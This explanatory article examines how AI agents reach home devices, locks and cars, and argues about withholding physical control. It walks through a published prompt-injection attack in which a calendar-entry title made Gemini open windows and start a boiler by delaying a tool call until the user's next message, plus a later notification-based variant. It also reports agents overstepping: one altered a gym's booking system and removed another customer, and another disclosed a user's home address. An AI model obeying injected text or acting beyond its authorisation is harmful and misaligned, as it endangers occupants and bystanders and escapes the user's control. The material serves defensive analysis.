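# AI agents in homes and cars: how users can limit the harm, and the case for withholding control

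## How an AI agent reaches a lock, a heater or a car

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop and takes actions through software. Unlike a plain chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent carries on to the next step even when the user is looking elsewhere, as an Associated Press article on KSL explained in October 2026. Over the past two years, technology companies have given such models access to household devices, mostly lights, blinds and thermostats, though some set-ups now include locks, alarms and garage doors. Agents can also reach many newer cars, because these cars have a mobile data connection and a manufacturer's app that can lock the doors or start the heating.

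The model only produces text. Other software turns some of that text into commands, so the harm an agent can do in a house depends largely on which commands that software will pass on and whose account it uses.

### One command, from sentence to device

Suppose someone tells a speaker in the kitchen to warm the bedroom to 20 degrees. Software turns the speech into text and sends it to the model, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. A tool is a function that the model can ask other software to run, such as one that sets a thermostat. The list comes from the hub, the software or box that sends commands to a home's devices. Examples of hubs are Google Home and Home Assistant, a free open-source program that people often run on their own small computer.

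The model answers with a tool call, a structured request that makes other software act. In Home Assistant's developer documentation, a tool call consists of the tool's name, the arguments that the model supplies (here, a room and a temperature) and an identifier. The hub checks the arguments against a description of their expected form. This check would catch a temperature written as a colour, but not the wrong bedroom or a well-formed command that nobody in the house wanted.

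Next, the hub has to reach the heater. Some devices accept commands over the home network or short-range radio, so the command never leaves the building. Others accept commands only from their manufacturer's servers. For many of these, the owner links the manufacturer's app to the hub, a step in Google's set-up instructions. The hub then sends commands over the internet to the manufacturer's servers, which pass them to the device. Such links usually use an access token, a revocable digital key that lets a program act on an account without the password. The token's scope is the list of actions it allows. For example, one token might let a program read a thermostat, and another might let it change the setting.

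The result then goes back to the model, which can make another call. Home Assistant's example code allows up to ten rounds of this per request, so a model asked to "warm the bedroom" may read the temperature, adjust the heater and move the blinds before the user hears a reply. Unless someone has added a further check, the hub treats a tool call the same way whether it resulted from the owner's request, a mistake by the model or a line in an email the model had just processed.

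### Four routes to the device

The most familiar route is an assistant that the platform's owner has built in. Google's is Gemini for Home, which serves the whole household and which Google distinguishes from the Gemini app, a personal assistant on someone's phone. In its release notes for spring 2026, Google (2026) gave examples of single spoken commands that lower the blinds, dim the lights and set a timer, or that start the vacuum cleaner. In May it added a feature that lets a user describe an event in ordinary words ("raccoon near trash bin") and have other devices respond when the model interprets a camera's picture as showing that event. Older, rule-based automation follows a fixed "if this, then that" routine with no language model. The new feature's action is also fixed, but its trigger depends on the model's interpretation.

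It is unclear whether Gemini can open a door as of October 2026. In November 2024, *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android* (Willison, 2024) quoted Google's warning that the app could not perform some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors, and would offer a link to the Google Home app instead. A user in an undated thread on Google's forum, *Gemini can't control devices that require a PIN*, met a similar limit with a garage door, and the reply suggested going back to the older Google Assistant, which still handled security devices. Android Authority gives "Is the front door locked?" as a standard query for Gemini for Home, so it can at least report on a lock. None of the sample commands in Google's notes from late April to early June 2026 unlocks anything, which is weak evidence that the restriction continues. It is also unclear whether Amazon's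 Alexa+, Apple's Siri and Samsung's SmartThings can open a door, and their limits can't be inferred from Google's.

A second route is to connect a general-purpose model to a hub. Home Assistant does this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that lets an AI app use another program's tools. According to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*, an owner can connect ChatGPT or Claude and choose from two built-in sets of tools. One lets the app read and control the devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The other lets it manage the hub itself, read every device's state, the logs and the history, and "perform any action". A new set-up offers the app both sets.

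The second set requires an administrator's login, which restricts who can make the connection, but in many homes the person who wants to connect Claude is the administrator. Claude also asks before it uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool.

This is much broader access than Home Assistant gives to models that run inside its own voice assistant. By default, those models can reach only exposed devices and can't perform administrative tasks. In *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, two engineers at Oregon State University, connected their agents to the hub's broader programming interface because the limited one excluded administrative work. Hobbyists can use an unofficial server that, according to SmartHomeScene, lets an AI do considerably more than the official one. Even the limited interface can give a model more control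 than its list of devices suggests. Once the owner exposes a script, meaning a saved sequence of commands, the model can call it directly as a tool, as Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains. A script called "leaving home" might lock the door, arm the alarm and turn off the heating in one call.

The third route is through personal agents, which work across a person's whole digital life and handle the house as one task among many. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and extend with "skills", small add-ons written by others. The directory StackFox lists skills for Philips Hue lights and Samsung SmartThings. Windley's *Childproofing the Control Plane* describes what connecting OpenClaw to Home Assistant would involve. An agent with Home Assistant's full list of commands can call `lock.unlock` or `alarm_control_panel.disarm`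 as easily as `climate.set_temperature`. Windley had not built the combination when he wrote, so his warning is based on a design and not on a test.

Muse, which Meta launched in September 2026, is the consumer version of the same idea. It runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's data centres with its own browser. Meta promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that users decide how much access it gets. According to InfoCity's *Meta выпустила ИИ-агента Muse для повседневных задач* (2026), a Russian-language report, Muse can work with smart-home platforms, among other services, and has three ways to connect to a service. It can use a ready-made connector. If there isn't one but the company offers a public API (an interface through which outside software can send requests), Muse can build its own connection with credentials from the user. If neither is available, it can use the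 service's website through its browser. Muse may therefore be able to reach a lock even if the lock's maker is not on Meta's list of connectors.

In October Meta added a more direct path, the Muse Home Link, a small plug-in device that puts the agent on the home network. There the agent can communicate with TVs, speakers and "anything else that exposes https", the protocol behind ordinary web pages, according to a Meta executive quoted in Engadget's *Meta wants people to build their own Muse gadgets, too* (2026). Many household devices have a web-based settings page. Few homes have a link yet, since Meta made 5,000 and is giving them to subscribers in the United States, as The Indian Express' *Meta wants Muse AI on more devices with new open-source project* (2026) reported. Finance.ua's *Meta відкрила код інструментів для Muse* lists integrations with Philips Hue, Sonos, Apple TV, Google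 Nest and Samsung televisions, but none with a lock maker. The Nest name covers thermostats and cameras, and the article does not specify which Nest products work. Meta advises people not to rely on these home-made gadgets and community integrations for home security, emergencies or health.

Muse asks for approval before it sends an email or completes a purchase but handles "low-risk" tasks without asking, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop, send emails*. It is unclear whether Meta counts operating a heater or a garage door as low-risk. OpenAI's "dots" are always-on agents that people can add to ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. The KSL article says they run on their own cloud computers and doesn't mention household devices. ChatGPT can connect to Home Assistant, but it is unknown whether a dot can use that connection.

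The fourth route runs through a car maker's app or programming interface. When an owner taps "unlock", the app sends a request to the maker's servers, which relay it to the car over the mobile network. An agent can send such requests through a hub that supports the make, through an interface that the maker opens to outside software, or by operating the app or website as the owner would. Home Assistant lists Dacia among its integrations, but the listing doesn't show whether an agent could unlock the car or only read its state. Such access can also disappear. Home Assistant's *Public Service Announcement* reports the removal of its integrations for Mazda's connected services and for MyQ, a garage-door system. It is unclear which commands Tesla and the other large manufacturers accept from an outside agent as of October 2026, or whether Muse or dots has a ready-made connection to any car.

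### The lock that nobody connected

In each of those routes, a person normally starts by linking an agent to a device on purpose. An agent might also reach a device through the person's email inbox.

Most online accounts let someone who has forgotten a password set a new one through an emailed link or code. An owner might connect an agent to her email to handle invoices and appointments, and never link it to her front door. If the agent has a browser, it could still request a reset on the lock maker's website, read the message, set a new password and log in. It would then have whatever powers her account has, which may include giving other people access. Droid Life's *Google Home and Gemini for Home Get Big Updates and Improvements* reported that owners of the Nest x Yale lock can manage its passcodes and schedule guest access from the Google Home app. Anyone who got into such an account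 could create a code that opens the door days later.

The risk that an agent could use a person's inbox to reset the password for a lock, heater or car is inferred from how password recovery works, not from an actual incident. But the access required is ordinary. Wallpaper*'s *Extended musings on Meta Muse* describes an agent that asks for the inbox, the calendar, messages and some banking tools before it is of much use. Meta protects passwords mainly by giving Muse substitute tokens in place of the passwords a user types in, according to El Comercio's *Qué es Muse*. That keeps the old password secret but does not obviously prevent the agent from obtaining a new one. Requiring approval before the agent sends an email would not help either, since a reset only requires it to read one. Government agencies in Singapore advise people not to disclose passwords or one-time codes to agents, according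 to CNA's *What’s an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?*. That is sound advice, but an agent with access to the inbox can find an emailed code without anyone disclosing it.

Several safeguards could stop an agent from getting into a lock or car account this way. The maker may require a fingerprint or send the code to a phone, though the code is less of an obstacle if the agent can also read text messages. The agent's developer may also block password resets altogether. It is unclear how often lock and car accounts have such safeguards, and an owner would have to check each account separately.

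### Four ways for it to go wrong

Even when nobody acts in bad faith, an agent can misread a request, pick the wrong device or get a number wrong. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator whom the Associated Press interviewed, gave Muse a minimum price for something he was selling online, and the agent suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged the error. A similar mistake at home could set a heater to the wrong temperature.

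An outsider can also hijack the agent, usually by prompt injection, in which the agent treats text, sound or images from someone other than the user as an instruction. A researcher at the security firm Cloudsine told CNA that his team had tested this by hiding instructions on an invoice in white text that a person could not see. An agent in a simulated bank followed them and redirected the money, although the system was not especially vulnerable. Attackers can hide such instructions in an email, a document or a web page, and researchers have used a calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini operate devices in a home.

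In the third case, the agent pursues what the user actually asked for but does more than the user authorised. Windley's example is the instruction "Make the house comfortable". An agent with the right tools could unlock a door for airflow or disable an alarm that gets in the way, because the goal rules out neither. In practice, it can be hard to tell what the user authorised, because people and software record permission differently. Muse also gave Robb's home address to a stranger, who turned up late at night. Robb had expected the agent to check with him first, but the software permitted the reply because he had earlier clicked "always allow", and his address was in the template Muse used for replies.

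These three causes need different remedies, but they may be impossible to tell apart afterwards. When a hub receives a valid command to unlock the door at three in the morning, the command does not include the reason it was sent.

In the last case, an attacker finds a flaw in the lock, the hub or the manufacturer's servers and sends commands directly, without going through a household agent. Home Assistant disclosed security flaws in several community-made add-ons in 2021, and later one in Supervisor, the component that manages the hub's operating system. Owners needed the fixes whether or not they had installed an AI agent.

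## The argument for withholding physical control, and the argument against

An owner who has not yet connected an agent to a lock or a car can decide not to. The argument for that decision has four premises, listed below. Security agencies and researchers have mostly made these points separately.

1. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so a stranger's text can become a command.
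2. Some physical actions are irreversible.
3. The harm can fall on housemates, visitors and road users who never consented to the risk.
4. Rule-based automation gives much of the benefit without a language model.

If all four hold for a device, the owner loses little by withholding control of it from the agent, and avoids harm that is hard to repair and may fall on other people. But they don't hold equally for every device. A bedside lamp that comes on by mistake does little harm, for example, so even if the argument is sound, it applies to only some of the devices in a house.

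### Whether a model can tell an instruction from other text

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. A hidden instruction in an invoice therefore reaches the model in the same form as its owner's request.

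Developers can mark outside text as data, scan it for attacks, or train a model to prioritize its owner's instructions. David C expects these measures to make attacks harder but thinks it "very possible" that none will ever stop them completely. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a fundamental and unsolved weakness in all such models, even though Meta has a commercial reason to play the problem down. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) lists 17 products and features in which researchers had reported data theft through prompt injection since April 2023. He is also suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through.

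The premise matters only if text from outsiders reaches the model. A stranger has little opportunity to manipulate an agent that receives only the household's requests and a list of devices. But personal agents are useful largely because they read email, calendars and web pages.

A model can also go wrong without an attacker. Fong reports in *AI agent OpenClaw sparks security alarm in China* that China's national computer emergency team named both prompt injection and misread instructions as risks when it warned about OpenClaw in March 2026. Removing outside text would address prompt injection but not misread instructions.

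### What nobody can undo, and who bears it

Whether harm can be undone depends on the action and the circumstances as well as on the device. An owner can relock a door in a second but can't undo what an intruder did while it was open. A heater that runs for twenty extra minutes wastes a little money, but one left running all weekend beside a drying rack could start a fire. An agent that can turn an oven off but not on will at worst spoil a meal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five partner agencies, similarly advises organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

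A recent case combines an irreversible action with harm to a stranger, though it didn't involve a household device. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an ABC News report from August about an AI agent that a customer had asked to book gym classes. The agent altered the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the agent could not reverse. The harm was small, and one case doesn't show how often agents do this. But the agent caused it while trying to do what its user wanted, without any attacker involved.

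The lack of consent can't settle the matter alone, because people already impose risks on their housemates and guests when they hide a key under a flowerpot or forget a pan on the hob. But it does change whose judgement of the risk should count. Chris Franco, an entrepreneur interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, lets his agents search his Gmail account. He accepts that they learn about sensitive family matters because he thinks the benefits to him outweigh the risks. His relatives share the exposure but may get none of the benefit. In a shared flat, the person who connects the agent should at least ask the others before giving it control of the front door, but a driver can't ask everyone else on the road.

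Compensation may also be hard to obtain. Douglas Wood, an attorney, told CBS News that if an agent with someone's credit card overspends, the card issuer will argue that the customer authorised the spending. Wood was discussing only purchases, but an insurer might argue the same about an agent that had permission to work a lock.

### How much a fixed rule can do

A fixed rule can lock the door at eleven and turn the heating down at midnight without a language model, and an email can't change what it does. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partners, advises operators of industrial machinery to ask whether an established technology meets their needs before they try AI. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also ask organisations to consider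 lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks that have little value.

Windley shows how fixed rules fail with the example of a rule that turns on the bedroom lights when a sensor detects motion. One night the lights wake the owner's spouse, so the owner adds an exception for when somebody is already in the room. Later the owner walks in alone and the lights stay off, because the dog is there and the sensor can't tell a dog from a person. Every fix needs another exception, whereas an agent could take the time, the household's habits and the likely intention into account.

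This is a good objection, but it concerns lights, where mistakes do little harm. People usually want something simpler from a lock. It should be closed at night and when everyone is out, and open only when someone deliberately opens it. Rules handle most of that well, but they are bad at one-off requests such as "let the delivery person in". Windley uses that request to show how much an agent would have to decide, including which door to open and for how long.

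An owner could also ask an agent to draft a rule, then read it and let the hub run it without the model. That keeps some of the convenience, provided the agent can't edit the rule later. Neither group of agencies measured how much of the total benefit rules can provide, so that is a judgement. But the premise seems strongest for locks and alarms, where the other three premises also matter most.

### The lethal trifecta, the Rule of Two and a front door

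Willison's "lethal trifecta" is one of two well-known rules of thumb for deciding which combinations of access are dangerous. He wrote it for people who connect tools to an agent themselves. The three elements are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward that could send the data to an attacker. An attacker could email an agent that has all three, claim to speak for its owner, and ask it to forward the owner's password-reset messages and delete the originals. Willison advises avoiding the combination entirely, since removing any one of the three stops the theft.

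Preventing an agent from sending anything outside the house doesn't necessarily keep a door shut. Suppose an owner follows this advice, but her agent can still read her calendar and operate her locks. Someone who knows where she lives sends an invitation containing hidden text that tells the agent to unlock the side door at two in the afternoon. The agent reads the invitation and sends `lock.unlock` to the hub, which passes the command to the lock by short-range radio. No data has to leave the house, because the attacker can check whether the door is unlocked by trying the handle.

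Willison defined the trifecta to prevent data theft, so it was not meant to cover this case. According to Willison, companies promptly fixed almost all the cases on his list, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could leave. That fix would not have stopped the agent from opening the side door.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two covers the door because it defines the dangers more broadly. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises that an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

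- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state (alter something outside itself) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the developer must find another reliable way to check them.

The agent in the example has all three properties. It reads invitations from strangers, has access to a lock and can move the bolt. The owner could limit the agent that controls the lock to input from the household. She could let it report whether the door is locked but not move the bolt. She could also remove its access to the lock, or leave all three properties in place and approve each unlocking herself. Withholding the lock is therefore only one way to satisfy Meta's rule. A lamp probably requires none of these measures. If it doesn't count as a sensitive system,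 an agent that only reads web pages and dims lamps has two properties, which the rule permits.

Meta's own agent, Muse, should need supervision under this rule whenever it can operate a lock, since it also reads email and web pages. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or against a user who approves a request without reading it. The rule also applies to a single session, and although a new session is supposed to start with none of the earlier text, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that an attacker can get malicious instructions into an agent's stored memory, where they can influence later sessions. For example, an instruction in a stranger's email that the agent read on Monday may affect what it does with the lock in a new session on Tuesday.

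David C describes a simpler test from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this test, a model processing information from someone should be able to do no more than that person is allowed to do. A stranger who sends an invitation has no right to open the side door, so an agent should not be able to open it while reading the invitation.

### A worked example with invented numbers

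Every number in this example is invented. A household gives its agent 20 commands a day, or 7,300 a year. Of these, 146 (2%) go to high-consequence devices. If the agent gets 0.1% of commands wrong, the household can expect 146 × 0.001, or about 0.15, serious errors a year. That is about one every seven years, and the chance of at least one within five years is slightly better than even.

This estimate is too high if many errors at a lock are harmless, and too low if an agent with access to the lock sometimes operates it by mistake when asked to control another device. The other 7,154 commands produce about seven errors a year. If one in a hundred of those errors opened a door, for example because the agent took "the hall light" for "the hall door", that would add another 0.07 a year to the estimate.

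To compare costs, suppose that all the high-consequence commands go to a lock and all the others go to lamps. Suppose also that a lamp error causes 50 cents' worth of annoyance. If one in 40 wrongly unlocked doors leads to a $20,000 loss and the rest lead to no loss, a lock error costs $500 on average.

| | Lamp | Lock |
|---|---|---|
| Commands a year | 7,154 | 146 |
| Error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
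| Average cost of an error | $0.50 | $500 |
| Expected loss per command | $0.0005 | $0.50 |
| Expected loss a year | $3.58 | $73 |

The lock receives 2% of the commands but accounts for about 95% of the expected loss. To make a lock command as safe as a lamp command, the agent would have to make a thousand times fewer errors with the lock, or one error in a million commands. This thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumed loss per error. If the assumed loss from a lock error is ten times too high, a lock command still has a hundred times the expected loss of a lamp command. Researchers have measured error rates for household agents in laboratories. If the true rate were 1%, every expected loss in the table would be ten times larger.

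Hijacking needs its own term because it doesn't depend on how often the household uses the lock:

**Expected loss per command = (p × c) + (h × k) ÷ n**

Here *p* is the error rate, *c* is the average cost of an error, *h* is the expected number of successful hijackings a year, *k* is the cost of one, and *n* is the number of commands a year to that device. A hijacking will usually cost more than an accident, because the attacker knows the door is open and has chosen the time. Suppose one household in a thousand suffers a hijacking each year and loses $20,000. This adds an average of $20 per household a year, or about 14 cents per lock command, which brings the total to 64 cents per command.

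Now suppose the household asks the agent to work the lock only twice a year. The expected loss from mistakes falls to $1 a year, but the expected loss from hijacking stays at $20, or $10 per command. A rarely used permission therefore carries an especially high expected loss for the benefit it provides, and an owner can remove it with almost no inconvenience.

The chance of hijacking is the hardest of these numbers to estimate because past rates may not predict future ones. Attackers will take more interest as more homes connect agents to locks, and one successful method might work in thousands of homes at once.

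The same calculation can favour giving the agent access. At an expected loss of 64 cents, the lock command is worthwhile for anyone who values it at more than that. Someone who would otherwise walk three metres to the door probably doesn't, but someone who can't reach the door might value it at many times that amount. Visitors and housemates would still share the risk.

### Replies to the argument

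One reply is that phone apps already allow remote control. A thief who gets the password for a lock's app can open the door from anywhere, and on this view anyone who finds that unacceptable should buy an ordinary lock. Since apps already carry this risk, the fair measure is the risk that an agent adds. An app unlocks the door only when someone, whether the owner or a thief, presses "unlock", whereas an agent that reads the owner's email can be led by a stranger's text to send the same command from the owner's account. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), written for businesses, makes the related point that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions the user has authorised. The agent's risk also adds to the app's rather than replacing it, since the owner will normally keep the app.

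When Google launched home controls for Gemini in 2024, it treated the two differently and sent requests about locks to its Home app. The warning that Willison quoted also described Gemini's controls as "for convenience only" and told people not to rely on them where a failure to start or stop could cause injury. An agent could cause harm this way even if nobody has attacked it, for example by failing to turn off the oven after its owner has asked it to and left the house.

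A second reply is that narrow access is enough. Windley proposes that ordinary software check each of the agent's tool calls against fixed rules before it reaches the hub. His sample rules forbid the agent to unlock doors, open the garage or disarm the alarm. They allow it to control lights and heating, and one rule limits changes in the bedroom to evenings when somebody is home. A hidden instruction may cause the model to try to unlock the door, but the software will still block the call. David C also recommends safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement.

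This is a strong reply to anyone who would ban agents from the whole house. But Windley's rules keep agents from controlling locks, garage doors and alarms, which is what supporters of withholding control want. The remaining disagreement is about partial access to those devices, such as letting an agent lock a door but not unlock it.

Narrow access may also grow. Windley describes an owner who lets the agent control the lights, then the thermostats, then the garage and the settings for holidays. Each step looks small, but the agent may end up with nearly as much control of the home as an administrator.

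A stronger argument against withholding control is that some people need it. Some can't easily reach a door, turn a key or use a touchscreen, and studies of disabled and older users report real benefits from voice control. Withholding control disadvantages them and may leave them dependent on someone else to open the door. But hands-free control doesn't always require an agent. Older voice assistants can operate some locks and garage doors with a fixed phrase and a PIN. An agent may be better at understanding loosely worded requests, so its benefit should be judged by how much it improves on a simple voice command. The case for an agent is much stronger when a simple command doesn't work for someone.

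People also give keys to cleaners and dog walkers, and two of the experts in the CBS News article compared agents with human assistants. Matt Fredrikson, who founded an AI security company, gives his agents a fair amount of autonomy but watches them with tools his company builds, which most households don't have. Sandra Matz of Columbia Business School pointed out that guilt can keep a person from betraying a trust, while an agent has none. For a front door, gullibility may matter more, since an agent might open the door because a message it read told it to, which few dog walkers would do.

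### Who advises abstention and who advises restriction

The official advice mostly favours restriction. In an article for the NCSC, David C writes that if a system's security can't tolerate the risk that remains after safeguards, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). He also suggests assuming that a successful attacker will be able to do whatever the agent's tools allow. For a household, that would mean asking what would happen if a stranger could use every control the agent has. According to New Business, the NCSC still encourages organisations to adopt agents responsibly, starting small and planning for failure.

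CISA and its partners came closest to recommending that physical control be withheld in their December 2025 advice on industrial systems. They wrote that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in those systems, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They also advised operators to limit AI's active control of machinery unless a person is involved, and to keep a way of returning to traditional automation or manual operation. By their account, language models typically work in a plant's business systems, sometimes on data exported from the machinery, while simpler predictive models work closer to the equipment. A household agent that can turn on an oven has much more direct control of equipment than those language models do. The advice doesn't cover homes, though, and a home lacks both the hazards of a power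 station and its trained operators.

The May 2026 guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including CISA and the NCSC, is also for organisations. The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, never giving them broad or unrestricted access, and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. When CISA (2026) announced the guidance, it emphasised limiting access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems.

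Two bodies address individuals directly. After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate told people to restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review and approve the agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other people. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists smart-home accounts among the personal accounts at risk. It recommends giving an agent as few tools and permissions as possible, with read-only access where that is enough. It also recommends requiring explicit approval for irreversible changes, but doesn't specify whether unlocking a door counts as one.

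None of these bodies tells householders to keep agents away from every device. The Australian advice permits an agent to control lamps, but an owner who follows it literally would have to decide whether unlocking the front door is a low-risk task. It hardly seems to be one, at least when the agent also reads messages from strangers.

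## Laboratory attacks on home assistants

Researchers have carried out an attack close to the hypothetical one in which a calendar invitation unlocks a side door. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, used the title of a calendar entry to make Google's Gemini open an apartment's windows, start its boiler and turn on its lights. Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen are academics in Israel, and Or Yair works at SafeBreach, a security company. They attacked only their own accounts and homes, but they used the assistant Google then offered to the public.

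### From a calendar entry to an open window

The attacker in this study needs only to know the victim's email address and send an email or an invitation. He has no password, no access to the model's inner workings and no training in attacking AI. The victim has already connected Gemini to a calendar and to devices at home.

The invitation also has to appear in the victim's calendar. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. The two stricter settings would block invitations from many strangers. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to leave the setting unchanged, and note that the attacker may be a spouse, a boss or a former friend, whose invitations are more likely to get through.

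The attack on the windows then had five steps:

1. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events.
2. Gemini's main model passed the request to a calendar component, which fetched the titles of the events and returned them.
3. One title contained text that imitated the end of the list and the start of new instructions. The main model treated that text as instructions.
4. The instructions told Gemini to wait, and to use its Google Home component when the user next typed an ordinary word such as "thanks".
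5. The victim thanked Gemini for reading out the events, and the windows opened.

The wait got around one of Google's safeguards. Only the main model could start a component, so the calendar component could not call the Google Home component itself. Yair explained in SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) that Google also stopped injected text from immediately activating an unrelated component. Waiting for the next message made the command appear to follow from something the user had typed. Johann Rehberger, another security researcher, had published this technique earlier.

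The researchers did not demonstrate the attack on a lock. They list locks among the devices that Google Home's tools can control and imagine a burglar who wants to unlock a door, but Google had already restricted what the Gemini app could do with locks. Being able to open a ground-floor window may be just as useful to a burglar.

The three household devices account for three of the study's 14 scenarios. The researchers sorted the scenarios into five classes according to what the injected text could affect:

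- **Short-term context poisoning** changes Gemini's replies in the current conversation.
- **Long-term memory poisoning** changes what Gemini stores about the user, so it also affects later conversations.
- **Tool misuse** makes the component that read the text do something harmful, such as deleting a calendar event.
- **Automatic agent invocation** makes a different component act, as in the attack on the windows.
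- **Automatic app invocation** makes Gemini open another app on an Android phone, such as a browser or Zoom.

| Class | Scenario | Risk found | Estimated risk with the researchers' proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive replies | High | Low |
| | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
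| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| | Starting the boiler | High | Low |
| | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
| | Locating the user | High | Low |
| | Streaming video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | Stealing details of meetings | Very high | Medium |
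| | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm that emails itself to contacts | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues demonstrated 11 of these. They argued that phishing and the worm would work as extensions of attacks they had shown. For disinformation, they relied on Rehberger's earlier demonstration.

### What the risk scores measure

The researchers rated each scenario with a method adapted from a standard that the car industry uses to assess cyber threats. They scored impact and likelihood separately and combined the two scores in a grid.

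The impact score is the worst of four ratings, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Opening the windows got "severe" for safety, because a burglar could climb in, and "critical" for privacy, because someone could photograph the resident. Its overall impact was therefore critical. The researchers rated the boiler "moderate" for safety and "minor" for money, reasoning that someone who is away might not notice for hours or days. They don't discuss whether a boiler running in an empty flat could cause damage.

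Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where a higher score means an easier attack. The attack on the windows needs only a laptop (3) and someone with roughly a computing degree (2). The attacker can strike at any time (3), must know an email address (2) and needs less than a day to prepare (3). The victim has to do something common, such as asking about their events (2).

**(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5**

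"Very likely" starts at an average of 2.4. If any one of the scores were a point lower, the attack's average would be 2.33, and the risk from the windows would fall from critical to very high. The risk from the boiler would stay high. Ten of the 14 scenarios were rated high or worse, which is 71%, although the paper gives 73%.

These scores describe how easy an attack is. They don't account for how many burglars would try one, how many homes have motorised windows or how many attempts fail. The researchers published videos of the attacks but no success rates. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of this kind of attack, notes that the hidden text takes effect only when the user asks about calendar events, and even then it may not.

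The study therefore shows how a stranger's text could move a physical object in a home through a widely available assistant. It can't provide the expected number of hijackings a year that the worked example needed, because that depends on what attackers choose to do.

### Google's fixes and a second attack

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In June, it sent them a statement listing several new defences. Gemini would ask for confirmation before more of its sensitive actions, including controlling devices. Google said it had also tightened its checks on links, added classifiers (programs that try to recognise malicious instructions), and rerun the researchers' prompts, with many variations, in internal tests. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported that,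 according to Google, the specific flaws were gone.

Google's statement called the techniques "theoretical", which is an odd description of attacks that the researchers had filmed.

The last column of the table is not a test of Google's fixes. It is the researchers' own estimate of what would happen if a developer adopted five defences that they proposed:

- keeping each component's working text separate from the others'
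- checking inputs and outputs with fixed rules
- asking the user to confirm actions that follow from outside text
- limiting how many tools the assistant can use in a row
- comparing what the assistant would do with and without the outside text, and asking the user if the results differ

Nassi and colleagues assumed that an attacker would need AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months to get past them. This assumption lowers the likelihood score to 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, just under the limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would make the attack "moderately likely" and raise the remaining window risk from medium to high.

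Yair's next project gives some reason to doubt that assumption, although Google's defences were not identical to the five on the list. The updated Gemini refused every time he tried the old trick. He then found another way in, by trial and error as he describes it, through phone notifications of messages from WhatsApp, Slack and similar apps, and again operated windows, a boiler and lights. SafeBreach reported the new attack on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement about the first one. Google confirmed on 14 November that improvements to its classifiers had blocked it, and SafeBreach published the details in June 2026.

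In the second attack, but not the first, Yair also got Gemini to save a false fact in its long-term memory and schedule a daily task. The assistant might therefore still be compromised after its owner had dealt with the original message.

The Hacker News (2026) and TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reported no evidence that anyone had used the notification attack outside the laboratory. This is mildly reassuring, but some attacks could go unrecognised, because a family whose window opened by itself would probably suspect a faulty motor before a WhatsApp message.

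The 2025 attack almost certainly no longer works on Gemini in its original form, but it is harder to be sure about variants. Gülen (2026) reported in January, in *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors*, that the company Miggo Security had found another way to abuse calendar invitations. It leaked summaries of the victim's meetings and didn't involve household devices, and Google fixed it too. This fits David C's expectation that defences will make prompt injection harder without ending it.

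Google's repairs also protect only Google's assistant. Someone who connects Claude to both a calendar and Home Assistant gets no benefit from a classifier on Google's servers. It is unclear how that setup, or Amazon's Alexa+, would respond to a similar message, and the results for Gemini don't show whether either is vulnerable.

### Televisions, overheard speech and a missed fall

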